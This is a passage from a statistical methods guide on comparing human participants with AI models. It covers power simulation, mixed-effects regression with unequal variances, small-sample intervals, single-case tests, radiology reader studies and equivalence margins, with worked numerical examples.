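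- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, items made up about 80% of the variance and prompts 2.7%. Spending the budget on three runs per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that added items first and then prompts.

A human-model comparison scored with an answer key should usually add items, but one with free-text answers graded by a language model may need more judges. If the same judge grades both groups, its general strictness cancels out of the difference, but any preference for machine-written answers remains. The variance of that preference across judges, divided by the number of judges, adds to the variance of the estimated difference.

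Messing warns that intervals based only on repeated runs give only a lower bound on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's overlapped for all 16. Messing's intervals can be too wide, because they allow for new judges and prompts even when a study makes claims only about the ones it used. In that case they contained the true value 99–100% of the time.

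New prompts have to ask for the same thing as the existing ones. Messing excluded one MMLU prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. If he had counted those responses as wrong, the prompt-related share of the variance would have been 70%. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed to be equivalent. He also warns against relying on a low temperature. This setting makes a model's answers less random, so runs agree with one another, but it doesn't reduce differences between prompts.

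### Simulating the study first

The variance formula is good for narrowing down the options, but it works in percentage points and assumes balanced data. The planned analysis is a logistic regression, and some participants will drop out. As Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain, there is no practical formula for the power of such models in general, so researchers simulate the study many times instead. Pargent, Koch and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on Tailored Simulation-Based Sample Size Planning for Experimental Designs*, also teach this approach. For a human-model comparison, the steps are:

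1. Choose the claim and the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 points. Researchers who care more about the size of the difference than about significance can set a target for the width of the interval. Buchanan, Elsherif and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning*, plan for precision in this way while accounting for item effects.
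2. Choose the variance components, from earlier data or a pilot. The item-by-group variance is the hardest, because it requires people and an AI model to have answered the same items. Since pilots are small, try several values. In the example, changing the standard deviation of the item-by-group effects from 10 to 30 points raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.6.
3. Convert these values to the logit scale. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) is a rough guide, so 10 points between participants at 70% accuracy is about 0.10/0.21, or 0.5. Then adjust the fixed effects until the simulated groups have the intended averages.
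4. Create a table with one row for every planned answer, including its item, group, participant and prompt. Use the real assignment of items to participants, and delete some answers to imitate dropouts.
5. Draw random effects for every item, participant and prompt, calculate each answer's chance of being right, and draw right or wrong answers.
6. Fit the regression planned for the real data, and record the estimated difference, its interval, whether it is significant and whether the software reported a problem.
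7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
8. Run the simulation again with no true difference. If much more than 5% of the results are significant, the planned analysis is unsafe at these sample sizes.
9. Vary the numbers of participants, items and prompts, and choose the cheapest design that still works under pessimistic variances. The software package in *Sample size planning for complex study designs* (2024) automates this search when several sample sizes can change at once and each has its own cost.

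## Fitting the model when variances differ and units are few

The planning formulas treat the variances as known, but a fitted regression has to estimate them from the data. When one group supplies most of the answers, it also supplies most of the information about the variances. This is a problem if the large group varies less than the small one, but not if both vary equally.

### When the large group varies less

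Suppose 50 people each write one essay and an AI model writes 5,000 on the same subject. The standard deviation is 20 points for the human scores and 5 points for the AI model's scores. The standard error of the difference between the averages is √(20²/50 + 5²/5,000), or 2.83 points, and nearly all of it comes from the human scores.

The classic *t*-test assumes that both groups have the same variance and estimates it from the pooled data. Since 99% of the essays come from the AI model, the pooled standard deviation is only 5.35 points, which gives a standard error of 0.76. If people and the AI model were equally good on average, the test would find a significant difference at the 5% level about 60% of the time.

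With 500 essays by the AI model, the false positive rate would be 43%, and with an unlimited number it would be 62%. With 50 it would be close to 5%, because groups of equal size count equally in the pooled variance. If the large group varies more, the test's standard error is too large instead of too small. With the two standard deviations swapped, it would be 2.83 instead of 0.76, and the test would miss nearly every real difference of 3 points.

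Welch's *t*-test solves this by estimating a separate variance for each group, so nobody has to throw away essays. It also uses about 49 degrees of freedom, as if only the human group existed, instead of 5,048. (Degrees of freedom measure how much information the data contain about the standard error itself.)

The counterpart in a mixed-effects regression is a separate residual variance for each group. The lme4 package can't fit this, but the R packages glmmTMB and brms can. In glmmTMB, the last argument does it:

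`glmmTMB(score ~ group + (0 + human + model | item) + (0 + human | participant), dispformula = ~ group)`

If each person gives only one score, as in the essay example, lme4 can model the unequal variances with `(0 + human | participant)`. This term adds variance to the human scores only, so it works as long as people's scores vary more than the AI model's.

If each person gives many scores, a shared residual variance causes a different problem. Suppose 50 people each rate 20 items, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 20 points for noise. The AI model rates each of 100 items 100 times, with a noise standard deviation of 5 points. The shared estimate of the noise standard deviation is then about 7.5 points. The regression counts the human noise left out of this estimate as differences between participants and between items, so the standard error of the average difference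 stays roughly right. But the weight on a participant's own average rises from 0.83 to 0.98, which nearly eliminates partial pooling for the people.

For right-or-wrong answers, the average *p* determines the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Two groups with the same accuracy therefore have the same total variance, and the 60% problem can't arise in this form. The groups can still differ in how that variance splits up. An AI model that gets the same 80% of the items right on every run, and the rest wrong, has no noise between runs. In a logistic regression, this consistency appears as large item effects, which is another reason to give each group its own item variance.

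### How much less model answers vary

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one person in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The variance of the answers was 87% of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% for GPT-5-mini, but these figures include differences between personas. When they gave GPT-5-mini the same persona three times, the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona left unexplained. That is about a tenth of the total human variance, or a standard deviation roughly 0.3 times the human one. The essay example uses 0.25, which is only slightly more extreme.

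*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares the spread of human answers with the spread of model predictions for the same people in four public data sets. The last column below shows how often the pooled *t*-test would find a false difference if the AI model in the essay example had the same relative spread.

| Data set | Model standard deviation divided by human, median | False positives in the essay example |
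|---|---|---|
| SocSci210, social science experiments | 0.49 | 33% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey in four waves | 0.58 | 25% |
| Megastudy, 18 studies with digital twins | 0.63 | 21% |
| ANES, a US election survey | 0.99 | 5% |

The ANES result shows that model answers don't always vary less than human ones. How much they vary also depends on the prompting method. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested two prompting frameworks on political survey questions. With one, the standard deviations were on average 0.423 below the human ones, and with the other they were 0.042 above. Answers from older models could be extremely uniform. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that in 80% of demographic subgroups, fewer than 5% of answers differed from the most common one, for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model.

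Researchers can make a model's answers more varied without making them more like people's. Ahn and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers in the Megastudy from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average.

Lin warns that low variance also distorts standardised effect sizes. In the essay example, a lead of 5 points is 0.25 human standard deviations but 0.93 pooled standard deviations, and the pooled figure mostly reflects how consistent the AI model is. Analysts should divide by the human standard deviation or report the difference in points.

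### Degrees of freedom

A regression with random effects has no obvious number of degrees of freedom. The example has 11,000 answers, 100 items and 50 participants, and all of them contribute to the standard error. The usual solution is Satterthwaite's approximation. If *v* is the estimated variance of the difference, meaning its squared standard error, then:

degrees of freedom = 2*v*² / variance of *v*

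The less certain *v* is, the fewer degrees of freedom there are and the wider the interval becomes. For a claim about people in general and items of this kind, the example has roughly 100 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval then extends 1.98 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, so the correction makes almost no difference. The correction matters when a few units contribute most of the error. If three prompts did, there would be about two degrees of freedom, and the interval would extend 4.3 standard errors on each side.

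For a single coefficient, the Kenward-Roger method gives the same degrees of freedom as Satterthwaite's, but it also corrects the standard error, which tends to be too small, as *A studentized permutation test for the treatment effect* (2025) explains for meta-analysis. The lmerTest package, described in *lmerTest Package* by Kuznetsova, Brockhoff and Christensen, offers both methods for regressions fitted with lme4. In the simulations in *Fisher Scoring for crossed factor Linear Mixed Models* (2021), lmerTest's Satterthwaite degrees of freedom are too low for crossed designs. This error is conservative, since it makes intervals slightly too wide.

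Both methods can fail when the interval is for a single unit. *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis* (Karl, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from drug testing, where differences between batches made up about 2% of the variance. For one batch, both methods gave 1 degree of freedom, while a method that counts them from the design gave 111. The multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit was therefore 6.31 instead of 1.66. When a variance component is close to zero, a small change in its estimate changes *v* a great deal, so the formula treats *v* as very uncertain. The same could happen with an interval for one item or one participant. An implausibly wide interval alongside a tiny variance component is a reason to use the design-based count.

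These corrections are for scores. For right-or-wrong answers, lme4 compares the estimate with a normal distribution, as if the degrees of freedom were unlimited. *Generalised Linear Mixed Model Specification, Analysis, Fitting, and Optimal Design in R* (2023) warns that standard errors are too small when there are few groups or clusters. The software it documents can apply a Kenward-Roger correction to logistic regressions, although this sometimes overcorrects in very small samples. Another option is the parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst fits the regression without a group difference, simulates many data sets from it, and checks how often they produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

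### Variances estimated from few units

A variance component is only as well known as its number of units allows. If the estimated standard deviation between units is 10 points, its 95% interval is as follows, even when every unit's own average is known exactly:

| Number of units | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 to 63 points |
| 5 | 6 to 29 points |
| 10 | 7 to 18 points |
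| 20 | 8 to 15 points |
| 50 | 8 to 12 points |

When there are about five to 20 units, Lin suggests checking the result with either bias-corrected standard errors that allow for clustering or the wild cluster bootstrap.

With few units, the software often estimates a variance of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. lme4 reports this as a singular fit. An estimate of zero does not show that the true variance is zero. Suppose the AI model's accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study uses three prompts with one run per item each. Each prompt's average has a standard error of about 3 points from noise alone. The estimated variance between prompts would then be zero about half the time.

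When a random effect's variance is estimated as zero, analysts often drop that random effect from the model. This removes the software's message but doesn't change the estimated difference or its standard error. If the true variance is not zero, the standard error is too small whether or not the random effect is dropped.

A better response depends on whether the claim needs the term. If it doesn't, the analyst can simplify the regression in the order decided beforehand. If it does, as with participants or item-by-group effects, she should keep the term and refit the regression with either a weak prior on the term's spread or a plausible value from earlier studies. When there are only a few prompts, narrowing the claim to those prompts is often the most honest solution.

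### Items that every run gets right

Items that an AI model always gets right are common, and they cause problems for a logistic regression because the logit of 100% is infinite. The AI model in the example averages 80%, with a variance of 0.07 between items. If the items' true percentages follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, the AI model would get about 28 of the 100 items right in all 100 runs.

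Random effects keep the estimates for these items finite by pulling them towards the average. But the estimated spread of the item effects becomes large, and a normal distribution may describe them badly if most items are always right or always wrong. Deleting the items would be a mistake because it would lower the AI model's measured accuracy and change the research question.

If the AI model gets every item right in every run, the group difference has no finite estimate, a problem called complete separation. The software typically reports an enormous coefficient with an enormous standard error, or sometimes a standard error near zero. A weak prior on the difference gives a usable estimate. A simpler option is to report the AI model's accuracy with an interval suited to extreme percentages, such as the Wilson interval. With 100 items as the units, the interval for a score of 100% is about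 96% to 100%. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would narrow it to 99.96% to 100%.

Scores can also have no variance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning task about doctors and nurses that people had done in an earlier study. In at least 99% of the trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Vitali and Banaji had planned *t*-tests but switched to rank-based tests, such as the Mann-Whitney test, because some conditions had no variance. The *t*-tests led to the same conclusions.

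Rank tests can still mislead when spreads are unequal. In the essay example with equal averages and normally distributed scores, a Mann-Whitney test would find a false difference about 20% of the time, which is better than 60% but still four times the intended rate. If every run gives the same answer, it is simpler to treat that answer as a constant and test whether the human average differs from it. The standard error then comes entirely from the human scores.

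### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. It underestimates variances because it treats the estimated averages as if they were the true ones. Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, corrects for this. In the simplest case, it divides the sum of squared deviations by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which raises the estimated variance by 2% for 50 participants and by 50% for three prompts. REML is the default in lme4 for scores, but lme4 does not offer it for logistic regression. Analysts should not use REML fits to compare regressions with different fixed effects, because their likelihoods are not comparable.

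REML gives a single estimate of each variance, which may be zero. The standard error of the difference is then calculated as if those estimates were exact, unless a method such as Kenward-Roger corrects for this. Bayesian fitting gives a distribution of plausible values for each variance, and the interval for the difference reflects that uncertainty. This helps most when a variance that affects the claim is estimated from fewer than about ten units. With 50 participants and 100 items, the two methods usually agree closely.

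Bayesian fitting needs a prior for each standard deviation. For participants, a half-normal distribution with scale 1 on the logit scale is a reasonable start. The easiest way to judge a prior is to convert it into percentages. If the average participant gets 70% right and participants have a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of them score between 46% and 86%, which is plausible for many tests. With a standard deviation of 5, the range would be 2% to 99.7%, so a prior that makes such values likely is not neutral. The prior may need to be wider for the AI model's item effects than for the human ones. In the example, the AI model's item effects have a standard deviation between 2 and 2.5, which a half-normal prior with scale 1 makes unlikely.

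To see how much the priors matter, the analyst can halve and double each scale and fit the regression again. The spread between 50 participants will hardly move, but the spread between three prompts may follow the prior closely. In that case the data contain little information about prompts, and the report should give the range of results. (The prior on the standard deviation between the two groups is a separate problem, best avoided by making the group a fixed effect.)

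Either method can also fail to reach a solution. With maximum likelihood, a convergence warning may be harmless, and a good test is whether refitting with several optimisation algorithms gives estimates that agree. Bayesian software draws samples in several independent chains. The usual requirements are an R-hat below 1.01, which means that the chains agree, an effective sample size of at least 400, and no divergent transitions. Divergent transitions are signs that the sampler could not explore part of the distribution, and they are common when a spread is close to zero and is estimated from few units.

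### Checking each group separately

A regression can converge and still describe the people badly. A predictive check simulates new data sets from the fitted regression and compares them with the real data. If the analyst checks all answers together, the larger group hides almost any misfit in the smaller group.

In the essay example, a regression with a single shared variance would simulate scores with an overall standard deviation of 5.35 points. If the averages are equal, the real scores have exactly the same overall standard deviation, so a check on all the scores together would show a perfect match. But for the 50 people alone, the simulated standard deviation would be 5.35 and the real one 20.

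For right-or-wrong answers, a good check of the regression for people is whether it reproduces the spread of participants' scores and the number of items that nobody or everybody got right. For the AI model, the number of items with 0 or 100 correct runs shows whether a normal distribution of item effects is adequate. The average is a poor check because almost any regression with a group difference reproduces it.

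### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this interval is too narrow with fewer than a few hundred observations. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. This interval, like a bootstrap interval, has zero width when every answer is right.

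For a single percentage, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. If all ten people get an item right, the lower limit of either interval is about 72%. In simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

Their main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals, however, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that serves as the prior. For a single percentage, this guarantees the right coverage on average. In further simulations with other true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. But coverage that is good on average can still be poor for particular accuracies.

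*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses a method based on the sample size and type of data. The paper takes a frequentist approach, judging methods by how often they are right over repeated samples. For two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same items, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and was much faster to compute. The Bayesian method also performed worse beyond about 125 items.

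The two papers disagree less than they appear to, since both recommend the Wilson interval for a single percentage and find that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, with eight prompts and 20 items, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. The Bonett-Price interval also resembles a Bayesian one, because it adds one to each of the two counts of items on which the results disagree.

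In a human-model comparison, the choice between these intervals usually matters less than the choice of units. In the sparse variant, with 35 of 50 human answers right, the usual interval runs from 57% to 83% and the Wilson interval from 56% to 81%. Neither paper tests a design that crosses participants with items, and Arawjo has not validated evalstats' intervals for differences between separate groups of participants. Evalstats' methods are useful for single percentages and for AI models that answer the same items, but the main comparison still needs the full regression.

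### A fitting checklist

1. Tabulate the number of answers, the average and the standard deviation for each group, and count the participants, items and prompts.
2. Use logistic regression for right-or-wrong answers. For scores, give each group its own residual variance.
3. Include every random effect that the claim requires, and write down the order in which you would drop the others.
4. Count the items that all runs, or all people, get right or wrong. If one group has no wrong answers at all, put a weak prior on the group difference.
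5. Fit the regression, with REML for scores. If there is a convergence warning, try other optimisation algorithms.
6. Look for variances of zero and correlations of 1 or −1. If one belongs to a term that the claim requires, or if that term has fewer than about ten units, switch to Bayesian fitting with weak priors or narrow the claim.
7. For a Bayesian fit, check R-hat, the effective sample size and divergent transitions, then halve and double the scale of each prior.
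8. For a REML fit, use Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom. For a logistic regression with few participants or items, use a parametric bootstrap.
9. Run predictive checks on the people alone and on the AI model alone. If either fails, change the regression and return to step 5.
10. Report the group difference with its interval, all variance components, the number of units behind each, and any term you dropped.

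## Reading the result as a difference, a rank among people or equality

The fitted regression gives the difference between people and the AI model as a logit coefficient, which means little to most readers. They usually want to know how many percentage points separate the two, how many people the AI model beats, or whether it and people are about equally good. Each of these questions needs its own calculation.

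### From logits to percentage points

In the example, people average 70% and the AI model averages 80%. The full specification, with separate item effects for each group, would give a β₀ of about 1.0 and a β₁ of about 1.6. Converting β₀ and β₀ + β₁ directly to probabilities gives 73% for people and 93% for the AI model, a lead of 20 points instead of 10.

The direct conversion sets all random effects to zero, so it describes an average participant on an average item, whereas the 10-point lead compares averages over all participants and items. These results differ because the logistic curve flattens out near 100%. The AI model's item effects have a standard deviation of about 2.5 on the logit scale. Its chance of a right answer is 93% on an average item, 99% on an item 2.5 easier, and 52% on an item 2.5 harder. The average for the easier and harder items is 76%, far below 93%. The human effects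 are smaller, so the direct conversion and the overall average differ by only 3 points for people.

Most readers want the average over all participants and items. For a claim about people in general and items of this kind, the analyst can calculate it by simulation:

1. Draw many new items and participants from the fitted distributions.
2. Turn each logit into a probability, separately for people and the AI model.
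3. Average the probabilities in each group and subtract.
4. Repeat this for many plausible values of the coefficients and variance components. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, takes the same kind of average when comparing one fixed AI system with a "future reader", a pathologist who was not in the study. The calculation averages over the possible values of that reader's effects instead of setting them to zero.

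A shortcut is to divide the logit by √(1 + 0.35σ²), where σ² is the total variance of the random effects on the logit scale. With variances of about 0.9 for people and 6.25 for the AI model, this gives 71% and 81%, each about a point too high.

The distinction also affects significance tests. If the AI model averaged 70%, the same as people, but its item effects still had a standard deviation of 2.5, β₁ would be about 0.6 instead of zero. When one group's item effects vary more, the interval for the difference in percentage points tests whether the two groups are equally accurate on average, but a test of whether β₁ is zero does not.

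The average item can be unlike any real item. On GAIA, a test for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that on most tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. They recommend a beta-binomial regression for such data because it allows success rates to cluster near 0% and 100%.

### Beating the average person and beating most people

The share of people the AI model beats depends on how much people differ in ability. In the example, participants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. A lead of 10 points therefore puts the AI model one standard deviation above the average person and, if abilities follow a normal distribution, ahead of about 84% of people.

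Participants' observed scores also include luck on a 20-item test, which raises their standard deviation to about 14 points, so the AI model beats only about 76% of them. Simply counting the participants who scored below 80% would give roughly this lower figure, and it would rise if everyone took a longer test. Analysts should therefore state which figure they are reporting. (If the AI model answered the same 20 items once, as a participant does, its own luck would count too, and it would outscore a random person about 73% of the time.)

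The share is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the AI model could be ahead of between 66% and 95% of people, even if we knew the spread of abilities exactly.

More data makes a lead more statistically significant but does not make it larger relative to the differences between people. A large enough study could establish a 1-point lead with little doubt, but the AI model would still beat only 54% of people.

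*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) scored 48 people and language models on eight tasks. The models averaged 0.52 and the people 0.48, but one person scored much higher than the other people. The models' scores varied more than the people's, and one model scored well above the others. The models' higher average doesn't mean that any given model is more creative than any given person.

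For practical decisions, the rank can matter more than the average. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) points out that people expect an AI system to match the average or median radiologist, although nobody demands this of individual radiologists. By definition, half of all radiologists are below the median. The paper asks whether those below average could move to other work and leave the task to an AI system that matches the average.

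### The single-case test

Neuropsychologists often compare one patient with a small sample of healthy people, which is statistically similar to comparing one AI model with a few dozen participants. Crawford and Howell popularised a test for this in 1998:

*t* = (score − mean) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*))

The mean and standard deviation *s* come from the *n* healthy people, called controls, and the test has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the spread of individual scores, and the 1/*n* accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated mean. The null hypothesis is that the patient's score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores.

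The one-sided *p*-value also estimates the share of people who would have a more extreme score. The *singcar vignette*, which documents a software package for these tests, gives the example of DF, a patient with brain damage who was less susceptible than most people to an illusion in which small objects feel heavier than large ones of the same weight. Compared with 28 controls, she had a *t* of −1.72 and a *p*-value of 0.048, so about 4.8% of healthy people would score lower. The 95% interval for that share runs from 1% to 12%. An ordinary *z*-score would give 4.0%, because it treats the controls' mean and standard deviation as exact. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person with synaesthesia, used the Crawford-Howell test because *z*-scores exaggerate how unusual a case is when there are fewer than 50 controls.

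In our example, the AI model's score is 80, the human mean is 70, *s* is 14.1 and *n* is 50. The denominator is 14.3, so *t* is 0.70 and the *p*-value is 0.24. About 24% of people would score higher than the AI model, with an interval from about 15% to 35%.

A one-sample *t*-test on the same numbers treats the AI model's score as a constant and divides its 10-point lead by the standard error of the human mean, 2.0 points, which gives a *t* of 5.0. This test shows that people average less than 80% on these items, whereas the Crawford-Howell test shows that a person could easily score 80%. The two tests have different hypotheses, although MRC CBU's *Comparing a within subjects group difference to that of a single case*, a help page from a British brain research unit, presents the Crawford-Howell test as the more conservative of the two.

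Adding participants hardly increases the power of the single-case test, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people. With 50 participants, an AI model has to score about 94% to be significantly above the human range in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With unlimited participants, it would still need about 93%.

### When a mixed-effects model does better

Like other tests on participant averages, the single-case test ignores which items each person answered. It also assumes that the case's score is as noisy as everyone else's. That is reasonable for a patient who took the same test as the controls, but wrong for an AI model with 10,000 answers, whose score is more precise than the human scores. The comparison in the example is therefore too conservative.

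A mixed-effects model separates ability from luck. In *Comparing a single case to a control group*, Huber, Klein and colleagues (2015) show that the Crawford-Howell test is equivalent to a simple regression with a variable that marks the case, and then add random effects for repeated measurements. The vignette applies this to 29 simulated controls and one case, who all answered the same four items. The mixed-effects model and the single-case test on each person's average gave the same *t*, −3.22. Mixed-effects models are more useful when people answer different items or different numbers of items.

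The full specification above compares the AI model with the average person, because the AI model has no participant effect. To compare it with individual people, the analyst replaces `(0 + human | participant)` with `(1 | participant)` and gives all the AI model's answers the same participant label. The standard error of the group difference then includes the spread between people, and rises from 2.9 to 10.4 points. The 10-point lead now gives a *t* of 0.96, which puts the AI model ahead of about 83% of people in ability.

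Huber and colleagues found that tests using Satterthwaite degrees of freedom had false-positive rates close to the intended level with about 15–20 or more controls. Likelihood-ratio tests needed more than 50 controls, according to the vignette.

Researchers may also ask whether an AI model's advantage on one kind of task is unusually large compared with its advantage on another. The vignette advises against mixed-effects models for the equivalent question about patients. In one simulation, the patient scored six standard deviations below the controls on both tasks, yet the mixed-effects model wrongly detected a difference between the tasks 61% of the time, compared with 5% for a Bayesian test designed for this purpose. AI models can be just as far outside the human range, though usually above it, so the warning applies to them too.

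### Medical reader studies

Radiology researchers have compared doctors with computer programs for decades in reader studies, where several doctors and a program read the same scans. They treat the doctors as a random sample of readers and the program as fixed. *Standalone CAD*, a textbook chapter on computer-aided detection, justifies this by noting that repeated runs of a program on the same scans differ much less than radiologists do.

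The program's score is not a constant, because it would change with a different set of scans. The chapter therefore subtracts the program's score from each radiologist's score on the same scans and analyses the differences, allowing for variation between radiologists and between scans. In a data set with nine radiologists, the program located 59% of the cancers at a false-positive rate of 20%, and the radiologists located 71% on average. Treating the scans as fixed gave a *p*-value of 0.00015 and an interval of 8 to 16 points for the radiologists' lead. Treating them as a sample gave a *p*-value of 0.04 and an interval of 0.4 to 23 points.

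Reader studies have an additional problem when doctors give yes-or-no answers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader clears. A cautious reader flags more cases, both diseased and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. For a given level of skill, the possible combinations of sensitivity and specificity form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve bulges outwards, so the average of two points on it lies inside the curve.

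Suppose one radiologist has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another has the reverse. They average 77.5% on both measures. But if the usual normal model of ROC curves holds, they are equally skilled, and a radiologist with the same skill and a middling level of caution would get about 83% on both. An AI system with 80% on both would beat the average of the two radiologists even though it is less skilled than either.

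Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used such averages. They re-analysed several well-known studies by fitting a summary ROC curve to the doctors' results with random effects. They then compared areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

- In a study of skin cancer, the AI system had an AUC of 0.94. The 22 dermatologists had 0.97, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.98. Only four of them were worse than the "average dermatologist" of the original paper.
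- In CheXNet, a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the AI system had an AUC of 0.77 and the four radiologists had 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. The original paper had reported a significant advantage for the AI system, but the re-analysis shows that the evidence was weak.

The argument against simple averages is convincing, but the exact AUCs are less convincing because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the data off published graphs. Also, when doctors all work at similar levels of caution, their results show little about the rest of the ROC curve.

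*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single radiologist near the median, the sixth best of 12, instead of averaging in one analysis. This gives a realistic radiologist for comparison but ignores how much radiologists differ.

Many studies don't report human results in a form that allows a comparison. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists the AUC of the AI system in 14 studies, but only three of them have an AUC for radiologists. The AI system's AUC was higher by 0.03 and 0.06 in two of these and lower by 0.10 in the third.

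### Showing that people and a model are about equal

A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal, because a small study may have missed the difference. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* calls AI-assisted senior residents "comparable" to consultant radiologists because the *p*-value was 0.051. The interval for the difference in AUC ran from 0.00 to 0.039, in the consultants' favour. The same paper calls the AI system "significantly higher" than the consultants, although the *p*-value was 0.21 and the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.05.

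An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. If the margin is 5 points, the analyst concludes that the groups are equivalent when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. A non-inferiority test uses only one end, to check that the AI model is not worse than people by more than the margin.

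The result depends heavily on the margin, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the trial's management group agreed on a margin of 5 percentage points before the study began. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* uses the same margin and gives the example of a fall in specificity from 92% to 87%. A wide margin can allow a clearly lower score to pass. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the AI system had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists had 0.95. The study still found the AI system non-inferior because the lower limit for the difference was −0.078, which was within the study's margin of 0.10 but would have been outside a margin of 0.05.

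The spread between people helps in choosing an equivalence margin for a human-model comparison. In the example, the 5-point margin is half the standard deviation of people's abilities, so an AI model that is "equivalent" to the average person could rank anywhere from the 31st to the 69th percentile.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. In the example, the standard error is 2.9 points for a claim about people in general and items of this kind, so the 90% interval extends almost 5 points on each side of the estimate. Even if people and the AI model were equal on average, the study would have about a 6% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Raising that chance to 80% requires a standard error of about 1.7 points, and therefore more than 160 items even with unlimited participants. In the sparse variant, the interval extends more than 10 points on each side, so it could never fit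 within the 5-point margin.

Averages can also be equal when many single items differ. Olayinka compared how often five pathologists agreed with a fixed AI system about cell nuclei, with and without suggestions from a different AI system. Agreement was 54.7% in both conditions, but in about 20% of the pairs of pathologist and nucleus, the pathologist agreed with the fixed system in only one condition, and the changes in each direction almost cancelled out. Olayinka did not call the conditions equivalent because there was no equivalence margin from outside the study, although one interval for the difference ran only from −0.3 to 0.1 percentage points.

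### When one interval lies inside another

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for HiBayES that needs no margin. It compares the 95% intervals for the performance of two AI models:

- If the intervals don't overlap, the models perform differently.
- If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive.
- If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equivalently.

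They call this a great advantage over significance tests, which can't provide evidence that two models are the same.

The rule fails when samples are very unequal. In the sparse variant, the usual human interval of 57% to 83% contains the AI model's interval of 79% to 81%, so under the rule, people and the AI model count as performing equally well. But the 95% interval for the AI model's lead runs from −3 to 23 points, so the data are compatible with both equality and a very large lead.

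The table shows how the rule's conclusion changes with the number of human answers. Throughout, people get 70% right and the AI model gets 80%, and each human answer comes from a different person and item.

| Human answers | Human interval | Conclusion from the rule | Interval for the AI model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% to 98% | Equivalent | −18 to 38 points |
| 50 | 57% to 83% | Equivalent | −3 to 23 points |
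| 80 | 60% to 80% | Inconclusive | 0 to 20 points |
| 200 | 64% to 76% | Different | 4 to 16 points |

The less we know about people, the wider their interval is and the more easily the AI model's interval fits inside it. If the true averages are 70% and 80%, a study with 50 human answers would find "equivalence" about two thirds of the time.

With equally large samples, the rule has the opposite problem. Two models with the same accuracy have intervals of about the same width, so one almost never lies completely inside the other. The result is usually inconclusive, however much data there is.

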